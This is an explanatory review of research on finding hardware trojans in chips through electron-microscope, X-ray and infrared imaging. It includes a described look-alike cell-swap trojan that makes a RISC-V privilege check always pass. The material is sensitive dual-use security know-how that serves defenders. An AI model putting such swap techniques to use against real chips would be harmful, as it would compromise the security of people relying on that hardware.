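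An attacker who has to replace several cells is more likely to be detected. If the inspector misses each replacement with a probability of one half, independently of the others, a trojan made of three replaced cells goes completely undetected only one time in eight. This calculation does not hold if the attacker chooses replacements that are hard to see.

The 517 false alarms amount to one for every 6,600 cells. At ten seconds each, one person could dismiss those from all four chips in less than an hour and a half. Puschner and colleagues could therefore have used a stricter threshold on the 28-nanometre chip and dealt with the extra false alarms, although this might not have exposed all three missed cells.

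Dust or debris affected 161 cells, which would explain up to 31 percent of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, one speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. An inspector who recognises the dust still cannot see what is underneath and has to examine the same place on another chip. The Bochum researchers recommended working in a clean room with a microscope designed for chips. A newer approach mills and images the chip in one instrument, so that air does not contaminate the surface between the two steps. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) reports that such an instrument produced clear images of a memory chip with little contamination.

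### The same images, analysed again

Puschner and colleagues suggested better images and better software as remedies for the missed cells. They published their images, abstracted versions of the layout files and their code, about 300 gigabytes in all, which made it possible to try better software first. Publishing such material is unusual in the field. Karadağ and colleagues found published tools or data for only 30 of the 187 papers in their survey and could reproduce the key results for only seven.

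Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images in 2026. Their method compares only the positions of a cell's vias and ignores its general appearance. To build a template for each cell type, they aligned 50 copies where available and kept the vias that appeared in most of them, which removes random errors. The original software checked whether a cell fitted its label poorly, while the new method checks whether another cell type fits clearly better. Noise that adds a false via to an image usually makes every type fit worse, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm.

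The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed:

| Replaced cells | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Found in 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms in 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms in 2026 | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The three missed cells were therefore visible in the existing images, and the original software had failed to detect them. On the 65-nanometre chip, the new method did much worse than the old one because it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods, since they fail for different reasons. They also write that the number of false alarms decreased on three of the four chips, but by their own figures it decreased on only two.

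This was not a second blind test, because the 2023 study had included pictures of changed cells and Moos, who had made the changes, was also one of the researchers in 2026. The result shows that software can find these particular replacements, but a new set of hidden changes would test the method more strictly.

### Wires, memory and other parts the test left out

The images from the back don't show the metal wiring above the transistors, so an attacker could cut a wire or connect it to a different cell without changing the images. The test also covered only the areas filled with standard cells, leaving out memory blocks, analog circuits and the connections at the edge of the chip.

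Changed dopants would also escape detection, since an inspector needs voltage contrast to see them. So would changes to the manufacturing process that don't alter the visible shapes, such as slightly different material properties.

To check the wiring, a laboratory has to expose and photograph each metal layer. According to Karadağ and colleagues, the laboratory usually first cuts through one chip to learn the thickness and material of its layers, which uses up an extra sample. It then strips the layers from another chip and has to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth. If the surface tilts, one side of the chip may lose a layer that still covers the other side.

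The software also has to trace the wires in the images. Metal looks bright against a dark background, but a little noise can seem to join wires that are very close together, and dust can seem to cut them. Wires also look different from chip to chip, so laboratories have often had to label some images by hand and retrain their software for each new chip.

In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) reduced this work by adapting an image-recognition model from Meta. They used images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, made with processes from 200 down to 20 nanometres. During training, they penalised the model for joining separate wires or breaking continuous ones, because an electrical mistake matters more than a slightly blurred edge. They trained it on seven chips and measured the rate of electrically significant errors, which also include missed and falsely detected wires. The rate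 was 0.72 percent on new images of the same chips and 5.53 percent on seven chips not used in training. The best earlier method they could reproduce had rates of 4.44 and 22.25 percent on the same two tests. A final version trained on all 14 chips reached 0.62 percent.

That is a large improvement, but if the rate applies to each wire, a chip with a million wires would still produce about 6,200 errors. Most of these would be false alarms in a comparison with the layout. An error would hide a trojan only if it occurred exactly where the attacker changed a wire and made the altered wire look like the original. Finding a trojan with the layout file is therefore easier than reconstructing an unknown circuit, where every error adds a wrong connection.

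### Scaling up to a large processor

The area that the blue team compared on the 28-nanometre chip was less than a square millimetre. A large graphics processor of the kind used for AI can measure about 800 square millimetres. A rough estimate of the imaging time, assuming the same speed per area, is:

36 hours / 0.962 mm² = 37.4 hours per mm²

37.4 hours per mm² × 800 mm² ≈ 29,900 hours ≈ 3.4 years

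The estimate of 3.4 years assumes one microscope running day and night, and it covers only the lowest layer. It depends heavily on the microscope's settings. At the speed the team achieved on the 65-nanometre chip, the same area would take 1.1 years, and at the speed on the 40-nanometre chip, 4.6 years. The estimate may be too high, because the team's images probably also covered some of the chip outside the area it compared. For a modern processor it is more likely to be too low, since smaller structures require smaller pixels. If pixels were a third as wide, there would be nine times as many, and imaging would take 31 years.

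The number of false alarms would grow too. At the rate of the 2023 test, 800 square millimetres would produce about 300,000, which would take someone 830 hours to check at ten seconds each. If the 2026 method for replaced cells kept its lower rate, there would be about 90,000, which would take 250 hours. Computing time is less of a problem because a laboratory can easily spread the work over many computers.

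A laboratory can also divide the imaging among microscopes, and about 41 of them would reduce the 3.4 years to a month. A microscope with many beams is faster. ZEISS says its 91-beam MultiSEM 706 images a square centimetre in about three hours with pixels 3.5 nanometres wide. At that speed, one layer of an 800-square-millimetre chip would take about 24 hours and produce about 65 trillion pixels. A processor with 15 layers to photograph would take about two weeks.

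This leaves out the time needed to prepare each layer, which becomes the harder problem once imaging is fast. Gehrmann and colleagues write that preparation and imaging together can take weeks to months. Engineers in RAVEN, a programme funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, developed a way to remove the layers of entire 10-nanometre chips. They worked from the back with a beam of argon ions and used water vapour to make different materials wear away at the same speed. They used the ultraviolet light given off by the surface to identify which material the beam had reached and decide when to stop.

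With a multi-beam microscope, the engineers could make out individual vias and wires at 10 nanometres. But brightness varied so much along the wires that conventional software had difficulty tracing them. Areas with capacitors also wore away more slowly than their surroundings, which left remnants of one layer on top of the next. Like dust, these remnants cover part of the circuit and cause mismatches unrelated to a trojan.

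Few laboratories can inspect chips on this scale. Karadağ and colleagues estimate that the preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, and they found a widening gap between the chips that academic researchers study and the most advanced ones in production.

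## Logic cells that look the same but do opposite things

In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues described software that found the three replaced cells Puschner and colleagues had missed on the 28-nanometre chip. But they also reported that some cells with opposite functions have the same pattern of vias, so sharper images of the vias would not help tell them apart.

### Measuring how alike two cells are

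To compare cell designs rather than individual noisy pictures, Dorschel and colleagues used the template for each cell type from their reanalysis of the 2023 test. Each template contains only the vias that appear in most of up to 50 copies of the cell. Their software identified vias as spots that stand out from their surroundings over a wide range of brightness thresholds.

This majority vote removes nearly all random errors. If each picture independently has a 20 percent chance of showing a false via at a certain place because of noise, the chance that more than half of 50 pictures show it is about one in two million. The researchers also checked the templates by hand and had to correct fewer than one in ten.

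To compare two cell types, they laid one template over the other. Two vias matched if the distance between them was less than half the smallest feature spacing of the process. The similarity of types A and B is then

S = matched vias / (vias in A + vias in B − matched vias)

The paper's example uses two versions of an OR gate, one with 13 vias and the other with 15. Twelve of them match, so S = 12 / (13 + 15 − 12) = 12/16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means that the patterns are identical. (The main text of the paper gives 1 − S, which is 0.25 for this example, while the table in its appendix gives S.)

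Dorschel and colleagues scored only pairs of equal width, since a wider cell would not fit in the gap and several narrower ones would be easier to notice. They also left out pairs with the same function, such as the two OR gates, because swapping them would not change the chip's logic.

### The closest pairs in four libraries

Most cell types were easy to tell apart, but three of the four libraries contained pairs with a score of 1:

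| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of all pairs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with identical vias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Similarity of the tenth-closest pair | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Cells on the chip that belong to an identical pair | 8,298 | 0 | 31 | 9,631 |

All seven identical pairs consist of a function and its inverse. Four of the five at 28 nanometres pair an inverter with a buffer, a cell that passes its input on unchanged. The fifth pairs an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, with an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. The pair at 90 nanometres is also XOR and XNOR. The pair at 40 nanometres consists of two "tie" cells, one holding a wire permanently at 1 and the other at 0. Of the ten closest pairs in each library, 40 in all, 27 are inverses of these kinds.

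A buffer usually consists of two inverters in a row, and a strong inverter consists of several transistors side by side. The two cells can therefore have the same transistors in the same places and differ only in their internal wiring.

The number of identical pairs does not reliably indicate how many places an attacker can use. The 90-nanometre library has only one such pair, but its two gates make up 1.8 percent of the cells on the chip. The five pairs at 28 nanometres account for 0.7 percent, and the tie cells at 40 nanometres are so rare that an attacker would have only 31 places to choose from.

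These shares explain why the 2023 test did not reveal the problem. The red team replaced six randomly chosen cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The chance that even one belonged to an identical pair was about 4 percent, and the red team would also have had to replace that cell with its look-alike. An attacker who has the library can look for such a pair.

### Is it the images or the library?

The images of the 28-nanometre chip were worse than those of the three older chips. A simple brightness threshold found the vias on the older chips, but Dorschel and colleagues needed the more elaborate method for this one, and extracting its vias took 20 hours on a laptop instead of one to two and a half. The templates average out most of the noise in the images, yet the 28-nanometre templates were still more alike than those of the older chips. The researchers therefore concluded that the library itself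 is part of the cause. They suspect that tighter packing forces the vias into a more regular arrangement.

Drawings of cells, which have no microscope noise, independently support this explanation. In *A Novel Approach to Unsupervised Automated Extraction of Standard Cell Library*, Wilson, Acharya and colleagues (2020) compared the contacts in two teaching libraries with about 350 cells each. The contacts were in evenly spaced columns in the 32-nanometre library, but the spacing varied in the 90-nanometre library, which made its patterns much more distinctive. The polysilicon shapes were also much more alike at 32 nanometres, so photographing that layer as well might not help much.

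Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to distinguish in more advanced processes, but their data support this only weakly. The average similarity hardly changed from 90 to 40 nanometres, then jumped at 28 nanometres, where they had only one library. The 40-nanometre library was easier to inspect than the 90-nanometre one, judging by the scores of the closest pairs in each. They also mention another group that found many similar cells in a 55-nanometre library but no identical patterns. How designers arrange a library's cells seems to matter as well as transistor size.

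### How often a swap goes unnoticed

A template is cleaner than any single picture, so the scores do not directly give the chance of missing a swapped cell. To estimate this chance, Dorschel and colleagues took all copies of both types in a pair, compared each copy with the template of the other type, and counted how often the software accepted the wrong label. They did this for the ten closest pairs in each library, using both their own method and the earlier ones:

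| | Methods from 2023 | Via positions (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | Template matching misses almost all swaps; via masks improve from the fifth pair on | Fails on the closest pair, misses almost none of the others |
| 65 nm | Template matching is mostly worse than the new method but better on two pairs | Misses about half for two pairs, about 20 percent or fewer for the other eight |
| 40 nm | Template matching misses most swaps; via masks are reliable for two pairs | Fails on the closest pair, better than the old methods on all but one of the others |
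| 28 nm | Via masks fail on all ten pairs | Misses very many swaps for the five identical pairs, far fewer for the others |

The new method is clearly better overall. At 28 nanometres it separated most copies even when the templates differed by a single via. Some of the rates are uncertain because the cells are rare. For example, the closest pair at 65 nanometres had only three copies of one type and two of the other.

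If the vias fit two labels equally well, the inspector can either accept the label in the layout file and miss every swap between the two types, or flag every cell that could have been swapped, which raises 9,631 alarms on the 28-nanometre chip. At ten seconds each, one person could check them all in about 27 hours, but they would be looking at the same vias that the software had already compared. Dorschel and colleagues doubt that a skilled analyst would do better. They noticed subtle differences other than vias in some of the identical pairs, but could not say whether these would be useful in practice.

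### Random and systematic false negatives

An inspector can miss a swapped cell because dust covers it or noise hides a via. These false negatives are random, and on another chip from the same masks, the dust will be somewhere else. If the inspector has an independent 20 percent chance of missing a given swap on each chip, the chance of missing it on all three of three chips is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent.

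A systematic false negative recurs every time the inspection is repeated. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, similarly defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or changes predictably when someone repeats a measurement. A swap between two cells with identical vias produces this kind of error if the inspector looks only at vias, so the inspector will miss it even after checking a hundred chips.

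This follows from how evidence adds up. Let V be the vias that the software finds in a picture. What the picture contributes to the choice between types A and B is the ratio

Λ = P(V given A) / P(V given B)

The inspector multiplies the ratios from independent pictures of the same cell on N chips. If each picture makes A twice as probable as B, ten chips give odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If A and B have the same vias, any V, including one distorted by noise, is equally probable for both, so each ratio is 1 and the product is 1 for any number of chips. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test that uses only the vias can do better than one based on this product.

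Whether a false negative is systematic depends on the method. At 90 nanometres, template matching missed almost all swaps among the ten closest pairs, and the same software would presumably have missed most of them again on a second chip. But the images contained enough information to distinguish the cells in nine of the ten pairs, and new software could use it. For the tenth pair, the inspector needs a different kind of measurement. Two cells with opposite functions must differ physically somewhere, for instance in the wiring inside the cell.

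The inspector can tell from the templates which pairs of cells are ambiguous, and from the layout file where on the chip those cells should be. On the 28-nanometre chip, the inspector would have to examine only 0.7 percent of the cells with a slower method, although these may be scattered over the whole chip.

Such cells can sometimes be told apart by removing the layers of another chip from the front and photographing the lowest metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to distinguish some pairs with very different functions, such as an inverter and a NOR gate that look similar at 40 nanometres. For the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nanometres, they expect little or no difference in the metal. Preparing the chip this way is also more expensive, and the software has to compare complicated outlines instead of dots.

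### A privilege check that always passes

To show that look-alike cells are enough for a useful trojan, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor core. Ibex checks whether the running program has sufficient privilege for each operation it requests. They replaced three XNOR gates with XOR gates in a 65-nanometre version of the core, and two inverters with buffers in a 28-nanometre version. In both versions, the check then passed every time.

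Adding or removing a single inversion can turn a real check into a constant, because "x or x" depends on x, while "x or not x" is always true. The replacement cells have their terminals in the same places as the originals, so no wires need to move. After the swap, any program on the processor could read stored keys or get around the checks that protect the startup software. A2 gives a program similar power, but only after the program sets off the trigger.

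The researchers did not have either version made, and they did not carry out an attack. They argued that they didn't need new images because the cores use the same libraries as the four chips that Puschner and colleagues had photographed. This argument is reasonable for how the cells look, but it does not cover problems that might occur in production.

The 65-nanometre version is also easier to detect than the 28-nanometre one. By the paper's own scores, no pair at 65 nanometres has identical vias, although the paper describes the vias of the original and replacement cells as exactly matching. Among the closest XOR and XNOR pairs in that library, the highest reliable miss rate was about one half. If the misses are independent, an inspection of one chip would miss all three swapped cells about one time in eight, and inspections of two chips would both miss all three about one time in 64. The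 inspector would also have to sort through the many false alarms the new method raises on the 65-nanometre images.

### Why testing should catch an inverted cell

Neither version has a trigger, so the processor allows forbidden operations from the moment it starts. Any program that attempts one and succeeds therefore exposes the trojan. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this but presume that the change would be hard to find with many functional tests.

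Ordinary factory tests should be very good at catching a single swapped cell. To find a gate whose output is stuck at 0, a test applies inputs for which the output should be 1 and checks whether the 1 arrives at a point that the tester can read. Swapping an inverter for a buffer, or an XOR for an XNOR, makes the output wrong for every input, so the gate fails the same test. With two or three swapped cells, the errors can cancel for some inputs, so tests designed for single faults no longer guarantee detection. It would still take some luck or careful planning for the errors to cancel in every test.

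The customer has to run these tests on the finished chips and compare the results with those calculated from the original design. The chip also needs circuitry that lets a tester read its internal state. An attacker might make the harmful behaviour depend on a rare condition, but Dorschel and colleagues write that this would take many more swaps and a more sophisticated design. The additional cells would also have to be look-alikes, and the attacker would have to find suitable ones in the right places in the existing circuit.

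Relying only on back-side images leaves a serious gap in the inspection of 28-nanometre chips. Thorough testing catches much of what the images miss, because the cell swaps that are hardest to see reverse a gate's output for every input. A2 has the opposite weakness, because its trigger hides it from tests but adds a cell that a microscope can see.

### How far the findings reach

The results come from one set of back-side images of four chips. Dorschel and colleagues did not try voltage contrast, power measurements or any other electrical test on the identical pairs, so "indistinguishable" applies only to images like these. They recommend supplementing the images with such methods, but how well any of them can tell an inverter from a buffer in a 28-nanometre chip is still unknown.

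The count of seven identical pairs could be too high, because two of them depend on templates built from very few copies of a cell. The 40-nanometre chip contains only two copies of one of the tie cells, and the 28-nanometre chip contains only one copy of a buffer in its fifth pair. The vote that removes random errors is less effective with so few pictures, although the researchers checked the templates by hand. The count could also be too low, because they could build templates only for cells that appear on the four chips. An attacker can use any cell in the library, including types the designer never used, and these may form more pairs.

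### Keeping look-alikes out of the design

The simplest defence is for designers to avoid the ambiguous cells. At 28 nanometres, the five identical pairs involve nine cell types, because one buffer matches two different inverters. Each type has eight variants, so Dorschel and colleagues gave the design software a list of 72 cells to avoid. Avoiding them increased their test design's area by 0.013 percent, its delay by 0.047 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. These increases are so small because the library contains other inverters and buffers, and the software can build an XOR from other gates.

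The designer has to bar both cells of a pair. If only the buffer were barred, the design could still use the inverter, and an attacker could replace it with the buffer, which remains available at the foundry. If both are barred, the attacker can still insert either one, but its pattern of vias will differ from that of the cell that should be there.

Banning the identical pairs still leaves pairs that differ by only one via, and the inspector will miss some swaps between them. But these misses are at least partly random, so better images or inspecting a second chip can reduce them. Dorschel and colleagues consider the cell types hardest to do without, such as flip-flops, a low risk because few have close look-alikes.

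The overhead was measured on a small core designed to run at only 50 megahertz. Fast processors need inverters and buffers of exactly the right strength, so avoiding some of these cells could add more overhead in them. The defence also has to be in place before the chip is made. Someone inspecting an existing commercial processor can only count its ambiguous cells, and needs the layout file to do so.

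Designers who have the detailed drawings of a library can score all its cells, including types they don't plan to use, without opening a chip. They could then choose a process whose library has fewer look-alikes. Dorschel and colleagues also call on library makers to ensure that no two cell types have the same vias, and preferably that all types differ by some minimum amount. A larger difference would let laboratories use faster and less precise imaging. Changing the libraries would be the more thorough solution, because designers would no longer have to maintain lists of cells to avoid.

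To make swaps harder, the researchers recommend digitally protected layout files, strict access controls and records of every change. These measures can stop a single person with access to the files, but they offer little protection if the foundry's management is involved.

All of these proposals assume that nobody has tampered with the library. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) describes an attack in which the design house receives a library containing cells with deactivated trojans, which the foundry later replaces with activated versions. The study converted two existing libraries, for 32 and 130 nanometres, and used them to build an encryption core, an Ethernet controller and a circuit for moving data in memory. Scoring the cells in such a library would not reveal the danger, because the designer never receives the activated versions. A foundry could also draw a new cell with the same vias as the original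 but a different function. Dorschel and colleagues leave this attacker out of their threat model, and a list of barred cells would not stop the attack, because the new cell would not be in any library the designer could check.

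## Imaging a chip without destroying it

A chip can't be put into service after a laboratory checks it with an electron microscope. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang (2023) compares this to a problem in computer security, where something can change after it is checked but before it is used. Even an inspection that doesn't damage the chip leaves such a gap if the owner has to mail the chip to a distant laboratory, because someone could swap it on the way back.

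X-rays and infrared light both pass through silicon, so in principle either could be used to inspect a chip that will still be used afterwards. X-rays can show individual transistors but take a very long time. Infrared light can image a whole chip in minutes with cheap equipment, but it blurs details smaller than about a micrometre.

### A lens made of software

X-rays have wavelengths short enough to resolve a transistor, but no existing lens can focus them that sharply. Ptychography instead computes the image from the scattered X-rays. The X-rays come from a synchrotron, a ring in which electrons travel at nearly the speed of light and give off X-rays when magnets bend their path. A beam a few micrometres wide hits the sample, the wires and transistors scatter it, and the scattered waves interfere to form a pattern of light and dark on a detector several metres away. The sample then moves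 by less than the width of the beam, and the detector records the next pattern.

A detector measures how bright the waves are but not their phase, the point in its cycle at which each wave arrives. Many different structures could therefore produce the same pattern. For a beam centred on position r_j, the recorded pattern is

I_j = |F[P(r − r_j) × O(r)]|²

Here P describes the beam, O describes how the sample changes the wave at each point r, and F is the Fourier transform, which turns the wave leaving the sample into the wave at the detector. Squaring the result discards the phase. The software guesses P and O, calculates the patterns they would produce, corrects the guess and repeats. Because the spots overlap, each part of the sample contributes to several patterns, so a wrong guess that fits one pattern usually won't fit the neighbouring ones.

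The resulting picture shows all the wiring layers on top of each other. To separate them, researchers combine pictures taken from many angles into a three-dimensional image. The reference data in *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) came from 2,000 scans of 200 spots each, or 400,000 patterns.

### Cutting out a piece or tilting the whole chip

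In tomography, the sample rotates about an axis at right angles to the beam, as in a hospital CT scan. A flat chip is the wrong shape for this because it is about 10 millimetres thick edge-on, and the X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe how their team bought an Intel processor for about $50 and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide. Their images of its wiring, published in 2017, have a resolution of about 15 nanometres. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos acknowledge in *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging* that although the X-ray measurement is non-destructive, preparing the sample destroys the chip.

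They and their colleagues therefore turned to laminography, which keeps the chip in one piece. The chip rotates about an axis perpendicular to its surface, and the beam arrives at 61 degrees to that axis. They demonstrated this on a 16-nanometre chip after polishing the silicon on its back down to 20 micrometres.

They had to thin the chip because silicon weakens the X-ray beam. At 61 degrees, the path through 20 micrometres of silicon is 20 / cos 61°, or 41 micrometres. If the beam weakens to 37 percent of its strength every 30 micrometres, about a quarter of it gets through. Through 0.3 millimetres of silicon at the same angle, only about one part in a billion would. More energetic X-rays would penetrate further, but the fine structures would scatter them more weakly. Laminography as demonstrated therefore does less damage than tomography, but an inspector could not use it on a chip that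 is still in its product.

The tilt also leaves a gap in the data. A three-dimensional structure can be described as a sum of ripples running in all directions, and each view captures only the ripples at right angles to the beam. Because the beam is at 61 degrees to the axis, no view captures ripples running within 29 degrees of the axis. This "missing cone" contains 1 − cos 29°, or 12.5 percent, of all directions. The missing ripples describe how the chip changes with depth, so the boundaries between layers remain ambiguous.

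The outlines of the wires within a layer are much clearer. As a test, the team put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer and compared the file with the X-ray image. Levi and Aeppli write that the flaw was immediately obvious. But a single flaw in a known layer is weaker evidence than the blind test by Puschner and colleagues.

### Four nanometres

In 2024 Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to study individual transistors in a commercial 7-nanometre chip. The sample came from an AMD processor, according to eeNews Europe's *4nm 3d chip x ray sets world record*. The team used a focused ion beam to cut out a piece less than 5 micrometres across and mounted it on a pin.

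According to the institute's account, *New X-ray world record*, a wobbling beam had limited the resolution. The researchers discovered this when they shortened the exposures and the patterns became sharper. But a short exposure collects too little light, so they took many at each spot, worked out where the beam had been in each one, and added together those with the same beam position. They also improved the software that combines the views, so that it could handle samples ten times thicker than before.

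The team recorded 14,000 resolution elements per second, each a cube 4 nanometres on a side. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours. These figures give about two billion elements, or 130 cubic micrometres, which is the volume of a cylinder 5 micrometres wide and less than 7 tall.

### How long a whole chip would take

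The same speed gives a rough estimate for a chip of 100 square millimetres, imaged to a depth of 1 micrometre:

100 mm² × 1 µm = 10¹⁷ nm³

10¹⁷ nm³ / (4 nm)³ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ elements

1.6 × 10¹⁵ / 14,000 per second ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 3,500 years

This covers the transistors and the lowest wiring but not the full stack of metal layers. It also does not account for the fact that nobody can put a whole chip into a tomography instrument.

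Brighter sources would help a great deal. The 2024 team used the Swiss Light Source before its upgrade, and Physics Today reports that the upgrade could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. Levi and Aeppli expect that better synchrotrons and X-ray optics together could one day increase the usable X-rays 10,000-fold. The table applies both factors to the 4-nanometre estimate and to two laminography scans of the 16-nanometre chip, assuming that speed rises in proportion to brightness:

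| Resolution | Measured | 100 mm² at that speed | 40 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nm | 0.09 mm² in 30 hours | 3.8 years | 5 weeks | 3 hours |
| 19 nm | 0.0013 mm² in 60 hours | 540 years | 14 years | 3 weeks |
| 4 nm | 130 µm³ in 40 hours | 3,500 years | 88 years | 4 months |

A coarse first pass saves time. It could reveal an added block of circuitry and show an inspector where to look more closely, but it can't check individual cells. The average cell on the 28-nanometre chip in the blind test covered 0.66 square micrometres, less than three elements at a resolution of 500 nanometres.

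Scanning only the most sensitive circuits is more realistic. At that average cell size, an encryption circuit of 15,000 gates would occupy about 0.01 square millimetres. A 19-nanometre scan of it would take 20 days at the measured speed, or about half a day with a source 40 times as bright. The scan would miss a trojan anywhere else on the chip.

Levi, a co-author of the 2024 study, said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits with a record 4nm resolution* (2024) that after a few upgrades there would be "no real barrier" to offering chip imaging below one nanometre as a service. A year later, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, wrote that such methods lack the throughput for large-scale chip inspection. Levi is also an author of that paper, so the two statements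 differ mostly on how soon the upgrades will make such a service possible. Some measurements are redundant because foundries build chips in flat layers, and the 2025 paper proposes using this redundancy to save time.

The Swiss upgrade is finished. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes new optics for the beamline and a fast shutter to cope with the expected X-ray power, but does not report a new imaging speed.

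### X-rays from a laboratory microscope

Synchrotrons are the size of a building, and few exist. A group at NIST has built an alternative inside an electron microscope. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) aimed the electron beam at a thin platinum film on the back of the sample, where it produced X-rays in a spot about 100 nanometres wide. The circuitry was about 10 micrometres from this spot and the detector 256 millimetres away, so the circuit's shadow was about 25,000 times its real size.

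On a 130-nanometre chip, they clearly resolved wires 160 nanometres wide and measured a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. Imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over ten hours, compared with more than 200 hours using their previous detector. They found that two hours of data would have been enough. Even at two hours per scan, imaging the same six layers across 100 square millimetres would take around 60 years.

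This method also required drastically thinning the chip, until only six circuit layers, 3.3 micrometres thick in total, and 8.6 micrometres of silicon remained. The instrument could make X-ray imaging available to many more laboratories, which would be useful for examining sample chips, but it doesn't yet allow anyone to scan a chip and then use it.

### Dopants and radiation damage

X-rays are unlikely to reveal a dopant trojan, because ptychography mainly detects differences in electron density and dopants hardly change it. A silicon atom has 14 electrons, a phosphorus atom 15 and a boron atom 5. Sugawara and colleagues give an example with one dopant atom per 242 silicon atoms. At that concentration, phosphorus raises the electron density by 1 / (242 × 14), or 0.03 percent, and boron lowers it by about 0.27 percent. Copper wiring, by comparison, has about 3.5 times the electron density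 of silicon. Huang lists X-ray ptychography among the methods that cannot detect changed dopants.

Transistors with silicon-germanium in their source and drain could be an exception. A germanium atom has 32 electrons, so if an attacker's change also replaced silicon-germanium with plain silicon, the difference should be large enough to see.

Radiation may be a more serious obstacle to using the chip afterwards. X-rays knock electrons loose in a transistor's insulating layers, and some of the resulting charge stays trapped. This can shift the voltage at which the transistor switches and increase its leakage. Levi and Aeppli mention that too much exposure can also deform the chip. The pieces cut from the Intel and AMD processors could no longer run, so those experiments could not test whether a chip would still work after imaging.

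By a rough estimate, the NIST scan gave the imaged circuitry a dose of around a million gray (a gray is one joule per kilogram). The detector recorded 40 billion photons. If each carried 8,000 electronvolts and the circuitry absorbed one in 20, it took up about 2.6 microjoules in a volume weighing about three billionths of a gram. Ordinary commercial chips often start to malfunction between 100 and 1,000 gray, although modern ones with very thin gate insulation can tolerate more. Collecting only two hours of data would have cut the dose to about a fifth, which is still far above that range.

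A brighter X-ray source would not solve the problem of radiation damage, because it delivers the same dose in less time. A coarse scan would do less harm, since it needs fewer photons. Before relying on X-rays to certify a chip for use, inspectors would have to scan working chips and test them thoroughly afterwards, including for early ageing.

### Infrared light through the back

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can still detect a little light in this range. Huang's method, IRIS, uses a digital camera without its infrared filter. Infrared lamps shine through the back of the chip, and the camera photographs the light that the lowest metal layer reflects. The chip can stay on its circuit board.

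Huang estimates that at 1,000 nanometres the sensor has a tenth of its peak sensitivity and that 0.3 millimetres of silicon lets through a tenth of the light. The signal is therefore about a hundredth of what visible light would give, but a stronger lamp and an exposure of several seconds can make up for this.

The wavelength itself sets a firmer limit. The smallest distance a lens can resolve is roughly

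d = λ / (2 NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For a wavelength of 1.07 micrometres and an aperture of 0.5, d is 1.07 micrometres. In air the aperture can't exceed 1, so no ordinary lens can do better than about 0.5. Huang's first images had between 1.1 and 1.9 micrometres per pixel, while a typical logic cell in a 28-nanometre process is only about 0.8 micrometres tall.

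Pressing a silicon lens directly against the chip would reduce the resolution limit to about 0.15 micrometres, because light has a shorter wavelength inside silicon. According to *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016), the features that distinguish logic gates were already close to the smallest that such lenses could resolve.

The equipment is cheap. In his December 2024 conference slides, *IRIS*, Huang puts the cost at under €300 for a manual setup and about €5,000 for an automated one. Aaron Becker's MIT thesis, *Open-IRIS* (2025), describes a motorised system he built for less than $1,000. It had a measured resolution of 3.47 micrometres, so a low price can mean noticeably blurrier images. Huang reports on his blog, in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, that his automated machine takes seconds per square millimetre.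 At ten seconds per square millimetre, imaging an 800-square-millimetre processor would take a little over two hours.

### What size of trojan infrared light can rule out

How much the imaging can detect depends on the manufacturing process. On a 130-nanometre chip, Huang could match the spots in his image to individual cells in the design files, and he thinks counting all the gates is feasible. On a 22-nanometre chip, a gate may be only a few pixels wide. He estimates that he can limit hidden logic there to a couple of dozen flip-flops, and that in the most advanced processes hundreds of extra gates could go unnoticed. The 22-nanometre chip had a rough back, so polishing it would improve the image. A blind test like the one by Puschner and colleagues would show how reliable Huang's own estimates are.

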